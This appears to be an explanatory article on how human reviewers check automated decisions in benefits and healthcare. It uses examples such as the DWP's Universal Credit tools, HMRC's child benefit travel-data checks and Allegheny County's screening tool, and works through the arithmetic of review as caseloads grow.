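# Human review of automated decisions in welfare and healthcare, and what limits it as caseloads grow

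## How automated decisions are made and checked in welfare and care

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check software's decisions about someone's benefits, home care or medical treatment. Governments and health insurers use this software because they handle very large numbers of claims, and most promise that a caseworker, assessor, nurse or doctor checks the result. Programmes differ greatly in what the reviewer sees and may change.

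In the United States, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and SNAP (food assistance) will bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027. Some of the extra work is going to AI rather than to government staff, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Mistakes at that scale can be serious. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over its Medicaid home care algorithm, told Axios that the system had cut the hours of thousands of residents. De Liban, who was an advocate for one side in the dispute, also found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

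An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or settles in practice even though an official signs it. Many official definitions are narrower. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development counts a decision as automated only where there is "no substantial human involvement" (*About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*). Under the current version of the standard, in force since 7 May 2026 according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Automated Decision-Making Standard* (2026), the ministry must add such involvement wherever it cannot sufficiently reduce bias, and the decision then stops counting as automated. UK data protection law has a similar boundary, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton describes as the absence of "meaningful human involvement", a phrase with its own legal tests. Under a narrow definition, an official's signature can stop a decision from counting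 as automated without changing how it was reached. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a wider view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone.

### Rules, predictions and their uses

The software is either rule-based or predictive. A rule-based system applies fixed, written rules to the data entered. For example, it might assign points for needing help with washing or dressing, then use a table to convert the total into weekly hours of care. A predictive model learns from past cases and gives a score or forecast for a new one, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, further divides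 predictive models into statistical regressions, which have a formula that a person can inspect, and machine-learning models, which hold their logic only as learned weights.

Plain rules can do the same damage as machine learning, though machine learning attracts most of the attention. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on US public benefits, treats both together because they share several risks: programmers may mistranslate a rule into code, the input data may be wrong, or nobody may be able to apply judgement to an unusual case. The report acknowledges that others prefer to keep simple eligibility rules separate from AI.

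What a reviewer can check depends on whether a decision came from a fixed rule or a predictive model. A faulty rule produces the same mistake for everyone whose answers trigger it, and a reviewer with access to the rule can trace its steps and find the fault. A predictive model will be wrong about some people even when it works as intended, because it estimates probabilities. The reviewer can often do little more than compare the score with the facts of the case.

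Agencies use both kinds of software to settle claims, to recommend results to officials, and to pick cases for investigation. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, for example, automatically re-grants Jobseeker Support, an unemployment benefit, when the claimant meets all the criteria and no issue arises. It has told ministers that it uses automated decisions in 33 processes (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). Claims that call for judgement are harder to settle this way, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, advises them to establish whether a decision involves discretion, and to take legal advice, before they automate it.

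Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied an employment-service algorithm that recommends programmes for jobseekers based on their predicted risk of unemployment. Caseworkers can depart from its recommendations. The people at highest risk are not necessarily those a programme helps most, so caseworkers could in principle improve on the recommendations even if the predictions were perfect.

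The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a predictive model to choose which requests for Universal Credit advances to check. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and people who have just claimed it can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, the software flags requests with a high estimate, which sends them to an employee for checking. The employee reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. To keep the risk score from influencing the employee's judgement, the DWP does not show them the score or tell them that a model referred the case, and it mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones.

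The department also uses the control cases to measure how well the model performs. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP calculated that the model was around three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk. This compares precision, the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong. But DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee declines the request, so the figure's accuracy depends on the employees' judgement.

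The department also states that the model involves no automated decision-making, because a person decides every referred case. That fairly describes the refusals, but the same assessment mentions advances that are approved automatically. A claimant whom no control picks out may therefore never have a human decision, though few people would object to an automatic approval.

### One claim from application to payment

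In an invented example, Margaret, who is 78 and has Parkinson's disease, applies for help at home. An assessor visits and fills in a questionnaire, and a rule-based system adds up the points: three for washing, two for dressing, two for preparing meals and one for moving about the house, because Margaret is walking well that morning. Her eight points put her in a band that gets eight hours of care a week. On a bad day she cannot cross the room alone. If the assessor had visited then, she would have scored four points for movement, and her total of eleven would have put her in the band with fourteen hours. The software applied its rules correctly, but Margaret gets six hours too few because her score reflects only a good morning.

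The assessor sees the eight hours on her screen and has to confirm them before the decision takes effect. Depending on the programme, she may be able to change them to fourteen, only correct the answers and let the software recalculate, or only add a note. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output does harm. In this case, the assessor confirms the eight hours.

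A caseworker steps in when the software flags an exception. The software calculates what Margaret must pay towards her care, checks her form against tax records and finds a small pension she left out. The EDPS considers conflicting income records one of the situations in which a welfare system should alert a person and, where necessary, hand over control. The caseworker can correct Margaret's income and her contribution, but he has no reason to look at her hours, because eight points is an ordinary total. Flags catch the kinds of problem that designers anticipated, and the EDPS warns that a system without an explicit mechanism for handing over control may continue even when its uncertainty is high.

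Margaret can then challenge the result before a review officer or, later, a tribunal or hearing officer. Under New Zealand's fairly demanding standard for this stage, the Ministry of Social Development requires human decision-makers who can correct the decision and look beyond the specifics of its automated part. A reviewer with those powers could ask Margaret's doctor about her bad days.

In the United States, due process generally entitles a claimant to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that these officers often defer to the algorithm, or lack the means to reach a different result because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria. An appeal also helps only those who bring one, and many claimants have no lawyer and cannot tell from the notice what they would have to prove.

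If Margaret does not appeal, the agency starts paying a care provider for eight hours a week. The decision can then be corrected only through quality sampling, in which auditors fully re-examine a random sample of decided cases to estimate the error rate. If they draw 400 of the year's 20,000 decisions and find 24 wrong, the estimated error rate is 6 per cent, or about 1,200 decisions. Margaret's file has a one in fifty chance of being in the sample. If it is, the auditors can send it back for correction. More importantly, they can report a pattern to the officials who can change the rules, for instance that the questionnaire underrates people whose condition fluctuates. The EDPS points out that sampling comes after the decision has taken effect, and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed.

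Health insurers have the same four opportunities for review, but different people take part. When a treatment needs prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before it will cover the treatment), the reviewer may be a nurse or doctor who works for the insurer, and the patient's own doctor may help challenge the decision.

### When a reviewer disagrees

A reviewer overrides an automated result by replacing it with another, as when the assessor changes Margaret's eight hours to fourteen. The override rate is the share of reviewed results that reviewers change. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support, and clerks could refuse its choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported early statistics in which clerks overrode the algorithm in just under 1 in 100 cases.

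An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software was wrong. This rate could reflect an excellent algorithm, but AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, found that staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

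Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which the top official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. The DWP withholds how widely it uses its anti-fraud model, so outsiders cannot work out what share of referrals staff cleared.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. An example is the assessor who watches Margaret grip the furniture on her way to the door, but confirms eight hours because the screen shows eight. Low override rates can also have other causes, as when a Polish clerk kept quiet for fear of a supervisor. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits of caseworkers and neglected their working conditions.

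Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result. For example, an assessor reviewing the care hours of someone with Parkinson's disease needs to be allowed to change the hours, see how the points add up, have time to read the file and understand the disease. Frota describes the opposite, a caseworker who is technically "in the loop" but lacks the authority, time, information or incentives to challenge the recommendation. The EDPS also holds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", which in practice means that the organisation must not reward them for something else, such as speed.

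### Which limit comes first

A programme can fall short on several of these counts at once, and it rarely has the money or political attention to fix them all together. It therefore helps to identify the binding constraint, which is the limit an agency must relax first because relaxing only the others changes little.

An override button on the assessor's screen is useless if the programme's rules forbid her to depart from the calculated hours. If Parliament then gives her the right to override but the agency allows 30 seconds a case, the binding constraint becomes time, because she cannot read Margaret's file in 30 seconds. The clerks in Poland already had a button and a formal right to use it, so a better screen would have done little for those whose managers forbade overrides.

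People hold four main views on what usually limits human review most. Some point to design, saying that screens, flags and working procedures keep reviewers from noticing errors they would otherwise correct. Others point to law, saying that reviewers lack the legal power to change results, or that claimants lack an enforceable right to a review that could change them. A third group points to policy and money, saying that governments largely settle the quality of review when they choose a programme's aims, budget and targets. Frota belongs to this group and holds that the determining factor is the policy logic, not the technology. A fourth group thinks case-by-case review is the wrong safeguard however well an agency equips its reviewers, and that the effort should go into testing systems before use, sampling their results and deciding whether to automate at all.

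## What happens to review when caseloads grow

An agency that takes on more cases without more reviewers has to give each case less time or send fewer of them to a person. The time available is:

minutes per case = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ (cases × share reviewed)

The benefit of review depends on how many wrong decisions reach a reviewer, and on how many of those the reviewer notices:

errors caught = errors reaching reviewers × share they detect

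A hypothetical agency makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year, and 40,000 of them (4 per cent) are wrong. Its reviewers have 75,000 hours a year between them, roughly the working time of 50 people, so they have 4.5 minutes a case if they review everything. If the caseload doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have 2.25 minutes, which might be enough to check that a form is complete but not to phone the person's doctor.

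Suppose the agency instead uses software to flag 10 per cent of the decisions, so that reviewers have 45 minutes for each. If the flagged cases contain 60 per cent of the errors, 24,000 errors reach a reviewer, and 24 per cent of the flagged decisions are wrong. Reviewers who detect 70 per cent of those errors catch 16,800 of the 40,000. The remaining errors include 7,200 that reviewers miss and 16,000 that the software never flags.

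Reviewing only some of the cases, but without hurrying, catches 42 per cent of all errors. Reviewing every case for 4.5 minutes would be better if reviewers could detect more than 42 per cent of errors in that time. This is plausible if the typical error is a missing signature, but very unlikely if it is a misleading assessment made because the assessor visited on an unusually good morning for the claimant.

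Flagging doesn't solve the problem of growth either. If the caseload doubles to 2,000,000, the agency can keep reviews at 45 minutes only by flagging 5 per cent of cases. If the most suspicious 5 per cent contain 40 per cent of the errors, reviewers would catch 22,400 of 80,000 errors. That is more than before, but the share caught would fall from 42 to 28 per cent, and the number of wrong decisions left standing would rise from 23,200 to 57,600. If the agency published only the number of errors caught, it could present this as an improvement.

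### Ways to stretch review

Agencies can save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases the software is uncertain about, or only those with the most at stake. They can also let software approve claims but not refuse them, or have people examine a random sample.

#### Uncertain cases

Many predictive models give a score with each result, and an agency can send every result below some threshold to a person. This works to the extent that errors are concentrated among the low scores. Breast-screening trials have used a related method to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read.

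The serious errors are those the system makes with confidence. If the invented agency flagged cases for review by uncertainty, its 16,000 unseen errors would all be of this kind. Hiring better reviewers would not help, because they would never see these cases. A rule-based system, such as the one that added up Margaret's points, may not produce a measure of uncertainty.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this kind of routing on a task with known answers. She had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions from MPs to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She used eight reasonable set-ups, which differed, for example, in whether the prompt contained examples or asked the model to reason first. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent. But when she flagged every output with a score below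 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent across the set-ups.

In the default set-up, the rule was fairly useful. It flagged 36.0 per cent of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent overall, so about two-thirds of the errors would have gone to a reviewer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent overall, so nearly every error would have passed without review. An agency that hired reviewers for the default set-up and later changed the prompt might see the review queue almost disappear while the software made about as many mistakes as before.

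Yorke notes that when the model reasons first, her method may take the score from a point before the final answer, so the result concerns this way of extracting scores, not reasoning in general. The routing was also hypothetical, with no reviewers, and sorting parliamentary questions is very different from deciding benefit claims. Still, the experiment gives an agency good reason to measure what its threshold lets through, and to repeat the measurement after every software change.

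An agency could instead run several versions of a model and send a person the cases on which they disagree, but versions of one model are likely to share its mistakes. In Yorke's data, the eight set-ups disagreed on 291 of 1,199 questions. On another 191, all eight gave the same label and the human coders had chosen a different one. Those 191 were just over half of the default set-up's errors, and a check for disagreement would have missed them all. Some may not be real errors, since a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis can reasonably count as either crime or social welfare.

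#### High-stakes cases

Reviewers can also start with the decisions that could do the most harm. Suppose that, of the invented agency's million decisions, 60,000 would stop somebody's only income, 80,000 would change an award substantially, and 860,000 would matter less. With time for 100,000 reviews, the agency can review all of the top group, half of the middle group and none of the rest. If every group doubles and the agency still has time for only 100,000 reviews, it can't even cover the 120,000 cases in the top group. The middle group's chance of a review falls from one in two to zero, although its cases are as serious as before.

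Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, derive this cut-off effect for scarce public services, such as housing for homeless people. The same mathematics applies to reviewers' time. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking with a system that reserves a fixed part of the budget for each group. If the agency reserved 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its reviews for the three groups, doubling the caseload would halve everyone's chance of a review, but everyone would still have some chance. However, half of the people who stand to lose their only income would not get a review.

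Somebody also has to judge the stakes in advance, and the amount of money involved is a poor guide to them. Six hours of care a week may look minor in a budget, but without them Margaret may have nobody to help her wash.

#### Approvals without a person

When software may approve claims but not refuse them, staff can spend their time on the decisions that claimants are most likely to resent. The DWP handles requests for Universal Credit advances in roughly this way. The checks still delay flagged claimants, by a median of one day according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the UK's National Audit Office. The report adds that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals for checks too often, and that they then had to find extra evidence.

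Approvals can be wrong too. An overpayment can leave the claimant in debt, and an award can be too small. Margaret's eight hours would count as an approval, so no reviewer would see them under this system. The agency also can't easily control the workload. If the invented agency's software proposed to refuse 20 per cent of claims, reviewers would have 22.5 minutes for each proposed refusal, and stricter eligibility rules could raise that percentage in the same year that the caseload grew.

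#### Random samples

Sampling is cheap because the number of cases needed depends very little on the size of the caseload. For 95 per cent confidence, the usual approximation is:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

If the expected error rate is 4 per cent and the acceptable margin is half a percentage point, the agency needs a sample of about 5,900 cases. Correcting for the size of the caseload gives 5,866 cases for a million decisions and 5,883 for two million, so the second million adds 17 cases. Reviewing the sample at 45 minutes a case takes about 6 per cent of the agency's reviewer hours.

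But the sample would contain only about 236 wrong decisions. Correcting them all would leave more than 39,700 people with a wrong result, unless the agency used what it learned to fix the rule or reopen similar cases. The estimate also counts only the errors that auditors notice. If they detect 70 per cent of errors, they will report an error rate of 2.8 per cent instead of 4. A sample large enough to estimate the error rate across the whole caseload can also be far too small to estimate it for a minority of claimants. A group that makes up 1 per cent of claimants would contribute about 59 cases, including two or three errors.

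The DWP estimates fraud and error from samples, as US states do for food assistance. The DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* describes a random sample of around 12,900 claims, or 0.05 per cent of claims for the benefits measured that year. Staff contact the claimants and ask for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details, so they can find errors that don't appear in the department's own records.

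### Hiring more reviewers: Targeted Case Review

The DWP has also hired staff on a very large scale to try to examine Universal Credit claims individually. In its Targeted Case Review programme, agents check existing claims for wrong payments. An agent reads the claim, asks for evidence, studies it and interviews the claimant by telephone. These steps show how much work a thorough examination takes, although the programme does not review new automated decisions.

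The programme began in February 2022 with seven agents. The DWP later concluded that it could not recruit enough people itself and hired the outsourcing company TP. By January 2025, TP had around 2,600 full-time agents working on the programme. They have no authority to decide entitlement, so they pass any case that needs a decision back to DWP staff. The figures below combine the National Audit Office's staffing data with DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The 2022–23 figures start in August.

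| Year | Full-time agents | Reviews completed | Reviews per agent per day | Reviews that found an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022–23 | 946 | 24,180 | 0.58 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 3,039 | 202,130 | 0.57 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 6,061 | 923,630 | 1.07 | 20% |

Even in the programme's fastest year, each review took an agent about six and a half hours, assuming a seven-hour working day. At that rate, the invented agency could complete around 11,500 reviews, covering just over 1 per cent of its decisions.

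Over the three years, agents found something wrong, including underpayments, in 243,600 of 1,149,940 claims (21 per cent). The share fell each year, for reasons that cannot be determined from the yearly totals. The DWP may have reviewed the most suspicious claims first and had to move on to less suspicious ones as it hired more agents. Agents also nearly doubled their pace in the last year and may have missed more. Overpayments were becoming rarer as well, with the estimated share of Universal Credit spending overpaid falling from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent between 2023–24 and 2024–25.

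The programme looks worse when compared with random selection. In 2024–25 its reviews found errors in 20 per cent of claims, while the DWP's random sample for its fraud and error statistics found errors in 24 per cent. The DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the sample counts any error of 10p or more and the reviews look for larger ones. That objection is fair, but it is still unclear how much the targeting achieves.

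The same figures imply that about 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong. Claimants usually have two weeks to send their evidence, and their payments can be suspended if they miss the deadline. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson expect the scheme to reach millions of people in the coming years.

The number of people on Universal Credit rose from 7.36 million to 8.34 million in the year to December 2025, mostly because the government moved people from older benefits, according to Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants*. At the 2024–25 pace, agents complete about one review a year for every eight people in the earlier caseload and one for every nine in the later one. This is a rough measure because couples share a claim.

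Selecting cases better would be cheaper than adding agents. The programme has chosen cases using simple rules, plus some at random. In December 2024 a minister told MPs that it did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). In November 2026 the DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to select cases. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's top official, said that it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

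A few weeks earlier, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had told MPs that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation, although an agent who suspects fraud will pass the claim to the counter-fraud team.

If a model had raised the share of reviews that find an error from 20 to 30 per cent, agents in 2024–25 would have found about 277,000 wrong claims instead of 187,800. But a model trained on past reviews learns little about kinds of claim that nobody has reviewed, and it may rank them as safe with high confidence. The DWP already uses random reviews to look for new types of error, and it would need them more if a model chose the other claims to review.

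The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, told IBTimes UK that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The DWP's own analysis of its advances model supports this claim for age and nationality, but the department had too little data to test it for disability.

### Growing without the reviewers: child benefit

In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays child benefit, expanded a check on claimants without the experienced staff it had planned to use. People who move abroad generally lose the benefit, but many do not report the move, so HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline records and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The records were unreliable evidence of this because they included people who had cancelled their trips, and a claimant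 who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK before HMRC suspended any payments. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), this check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments in the other 3,656 cases and eventually found 61 per cent of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other child benefit checks. HMRC considered the pilot a success, but despite the payroll check, 1,411 eligible claimants lost their payments while it investigated.

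HMRC planned to staff the full programme with people who had experience of tax credit investigations. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers and decided the payroll check was too complicated for them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. New enquiries then rose from 268 in the week of 8 September 2025 to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants in all.

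HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension manually. But without the payroll check, those staff had much less evidence to weigh against the travel record.

Northern Ireland was a particular problem because residents who flew out of the UK and came home through Dublin and across the land border looked as if they had emigrated. The pilot drew on 200,000 claimants, but Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that it had probably covered only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the pattern (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

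HMRC's head told MPs that payments to 17,048 people had resumed by the end of December 2025. That figure, which was widely reported, including by Dunton, is not the number found entitled. By April 2026, according to the National Audit Office, HMRC had confirmed 8,829 claimants as eligible and cleared another 5,327 through payroll records, together 59 per cent of cases. It had found 9,010 ineligible, or 38 per cent, and 628 cases were still open. If both sets of figures are right, HMRC had resumed payments to at least 2,264 people whom it later judged ineligible. Some of the 59 per cent may not have been entitled either, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents.

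The 5,327 cases are the clearest measure of the harm caused by the missing check. HMRC cleared them by mid-November, once it had trained the new staff, by using a simplified version of the check on records it had held all along. Moving the check also saved little work. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for every suspension. Many claimants had to answer a 14-page form with 73 questions, although HMRC had predicted in its own assessment only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people. A committee of MPs called the approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

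HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and resumed in March 2026 at 50 a week. Staff now check payroll records first, claimants have at least a month to respond before a suspension, and during the first months a separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC raised the number to 100 a week in late April. At that rate, and with 38 per cent of claimants ineligible, it would find about 2,000 ineligible claims a year, while its original plan assumed 75,000 over five years.

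When the caseload grew in 2025, HMRC lacked people who could do the payroll check, and it expanded the programme without them. Money was probably not the constraint, since the Treasury had funded recruitment and HMRC expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent. HMRC intends to expand the programme again as experienced officers join, and the National Audit Office recommends that it reassess the risks, costs and benefits before it does so.

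## The view that design is the limit

People who regard design as the main limit on human review think most reviewers can recognise a wrong decision, but the procedure gives them the evidence too late, the screen hides it, or nothing prompts them to look. They would consider HMRC's child benefit checks typical, because HMRC held the records that cleared 5,327 claimants but checked those records too late.

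Margaret's assessor may well know that Parkinson's disease is worse on some days than on others. But the questionnaire has no box for bad days, and the figure of eight hours appears before the assessor has formed a view. The assessor can confirm that figure with one click but has to fill in a form to change it. An agency could fix all of this without a new law and probably without more staff. A better screen also reaches every reviewer at once, so its cost barely rises when the caseload doubles.

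Regulators and advocates have turned this idea into practical advice. The EDPS devotes much of its paper to assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic, such as that people who supervise a system will know when to step in. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, lists questions for organisations about their people, technology, process and governance. The authority finalised the guidance that July. In a report co-published by the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend tools and working conditions for benefits staff.

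None of them thinks a good interface is enough. The EDPS rejects human oversight as an excuse for deploying a defective system, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to ask first whether they should use an algorithm at all. They also concede that existing research hasn't established which techniques work in benefits offices.

### What reviewers see, and when

An agency can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before the software shows its result. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first figure or label one sees. Margaret's assessor would enter fourteen hours and only then see the software's figure of eight. She could still accept eight, but she would have to give up her own figure, and the agency would have a record of the disagreement. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment in which wrong advice from an algorithm swayed people less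 if they had judged the case first.

This only works if the reviewer can form a judgement without the software. An assessor who has visited Margaret can estimate her care hours, but few people could estimate the probability of fraud from a claim form. The DWP can hide the score from its employees because its model only chooses the cases. Making a judgement in advance also takes about as long as deciding without software, so it uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a less time-consuming variant, in which assessors regularly decide some cases without the algorithm.

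The order of the cases matters too. The Dutch authority warns that if a list is alphabetical by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

Showing reasons and uncertainty should help reviewers decide where to look. For a rule-based system, the explanation can be complete. An entry such as "moving about the house, one point, observed on the morning of the visit" would point Margaret's assessor to the doubtful answer. For a complicated predictive model, the usual methods only approximate how the inputs affected the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that a risk score of 0.5 means little to a person who doesn't know how it compares with other scores, and that showing it in red can suggest guilt.

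Explanations can also make matters worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations could reduce overreliance, particularly when the task was hard and the explanation simple. Explanations probably help much more when the reviewer can check them against something. Margaret's assessor can check the point for mobility against what she knows of Margaret's week, but an investigator told that someone is "high risk because of age and address" has nothing to verify.

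Confidence scores have a similar problem, since Yorke's experiment showed how much they can change with the wording of a prompt. They are most useful when the agency has measured how often results with a given score are wrong.

Reviewers who can see the whole file can find mistakes in the information that went into the software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff see the data as the claimant entered it, alongside information from other sources. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary amount into a suspiciously large one. A person would quickly spot the typing error, while an explanation of the score would correctly show that the amount was unusually high. Similarly, an empty address field may look like an omission when the person's address is protected.

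The reviewer then needs to be able to correct the entry or contact the claimant. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would prevent Margaret's assessor from doing either. But the Dutch authority warns that too much data can overwhelm assessors, that their own prejudices may affect how they read it, and that claimants may find further questions a burden.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers who see hundreds of correct results in a row tend to pay less attention to the next one. Airport security addresses this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS suggests as a model. The software occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image of a bag, and the screener finds out at once whether they caught it. Screeners know that any bag could be a test, and their employer learns how many they miss.

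A benefits agency could do the same with fictitious claimants. This would help it estimate the share of errors that reviewers detect, which is one of the hardest quantities in the arithmetic of review to observe. If the invented agency from the previous section planted 400 wrong decisions among its 100,000 reviews and its staff caught 280, the estimated detection rate would be 70 per cent, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. The tests would take 300 of its 75,000 reviewer hours. Estimates for individual reviewers would be much less precise, though. Someone who caught 35 of 50 planted errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 57 to 83 per cent.

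An agency can also plant only the kinds of error it can think of. If it didn't know that its questionnaire underrated people with fluctuating conditions, it would be unlikely to plant a case like Margaret's. It could make the tests more realistic by basing them on decisions that tribunals had overturned.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes other ways to interrupt routine, such as asking control questions and varying how results are presented. For example, the software might show separate risks of theft, burglary and vandalism instead of one general score. The authority cautions that a different presentation may change the decision, which would be unfair if the cases of two people in the same position were presented differently.

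Reviewers should get feedback on their past overrides so that they learn when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. They can trust it too little as well as too much, since people also reject good advice from algorithms, which researchers call algorithmic aversion. Suppose an assessor raises the care hours of 30 people with Parkinson's disease, and later visits confirm that 27 needed the increase. She should keep making such changes, and her agency should probably change the questionnaire. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly argue that if an algorithm regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too few hours of home care, senior staff should correct the algorithm rather than leave caseworkers to fix each decision.

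An agency needs to record who overrides what, and why, before it can do any of this. The final Dutch guidance includes override rates among the things to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. A sudden change is more informative than a single figure, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise managers to investigate if overrides suddenly become rare.

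Outcomes are harder to collect than override rates. If a reviewer clears a claimant whom the software flagged, the claim may never be checked again. The agency would have to re-examine some cleared cases to tell her whether she was right.

The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, preferably one who doesn't know what the first decided if the aim is independent judgement. In the invented agency, two reviewers who each caught 70 per cent of errors, independently of each other, would together catch 91 per cent. But reviewing each case twice would halve the number of cases they could cover. If the agency chose that half at random, it would catch 10,920 errors a year, compared with 16,800 if single reviewers worked through all the flagged cases. A second review therefore makes sense only for decisions where a mistake would be disastrous.

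### Time and training

A limit on cases per day is meant to give a reviewer time to telephone a claimant's doctor without falling behind. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, declines to set a standard time per case because the right time depends on the decision, but it asks organisations how many cases their assessors handle and whether assessors must complete a minimum number each day. At 45 minutes a case, a reviewer can complete nine in a seven-hour day.

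When the caseload grows, a limit of this kind makes the shortage visible. If the invented agency's caseload doubled and it still flagged 10 per cent of decisions, its reviewers would receive 200,000 cases a year and complete 100,000, leaving the other half waiting. Without the limit, managers could shorten each review to 22.5 minutes, and the queue would not show the shortage. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that staff numbers and time should increase with the number of algorithmic decisions. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when a lack of oversight delays decisions, so that the agency would bear the consequences of understaffing instead of claimants.

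Training should cover what the software gets wrong. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real cases in which the system failed, and cites research in which experiencing failures directly reduced automation bias. Margaret's assessor would probably benefit more from half an hour on three people with fluctuating conditions than from a day on how the points table works. The EDPS also wants operators to know which kind of mistake does more harm, since an investigator who worries mainly about missed fraud will read a doubtful file differently from one who worries about stopping somebody's income.

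When a review requires more knowledge than one person can reasonably learn, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a team in which a specialist in the decision works with colleagues who understand the algorithm. Training also seems weak on its own. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report research in which people struggled to interpret algorithmic scores and judge their accuracy even after training, and they say it is still unclear what good training for benefits staff would look like.

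### The call screeners of Allegheny County

The best-known field evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong result comes from child welfare. In 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for calls to its child abuse and neglect hotline. The model uses administrative records to score each referral from 1 to 20 on the estimated risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A call screener considers the score alongside the caller's allegation and the family's records, then decides whether the county should investigate. The county investigates the highest-scoring referrals by default, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

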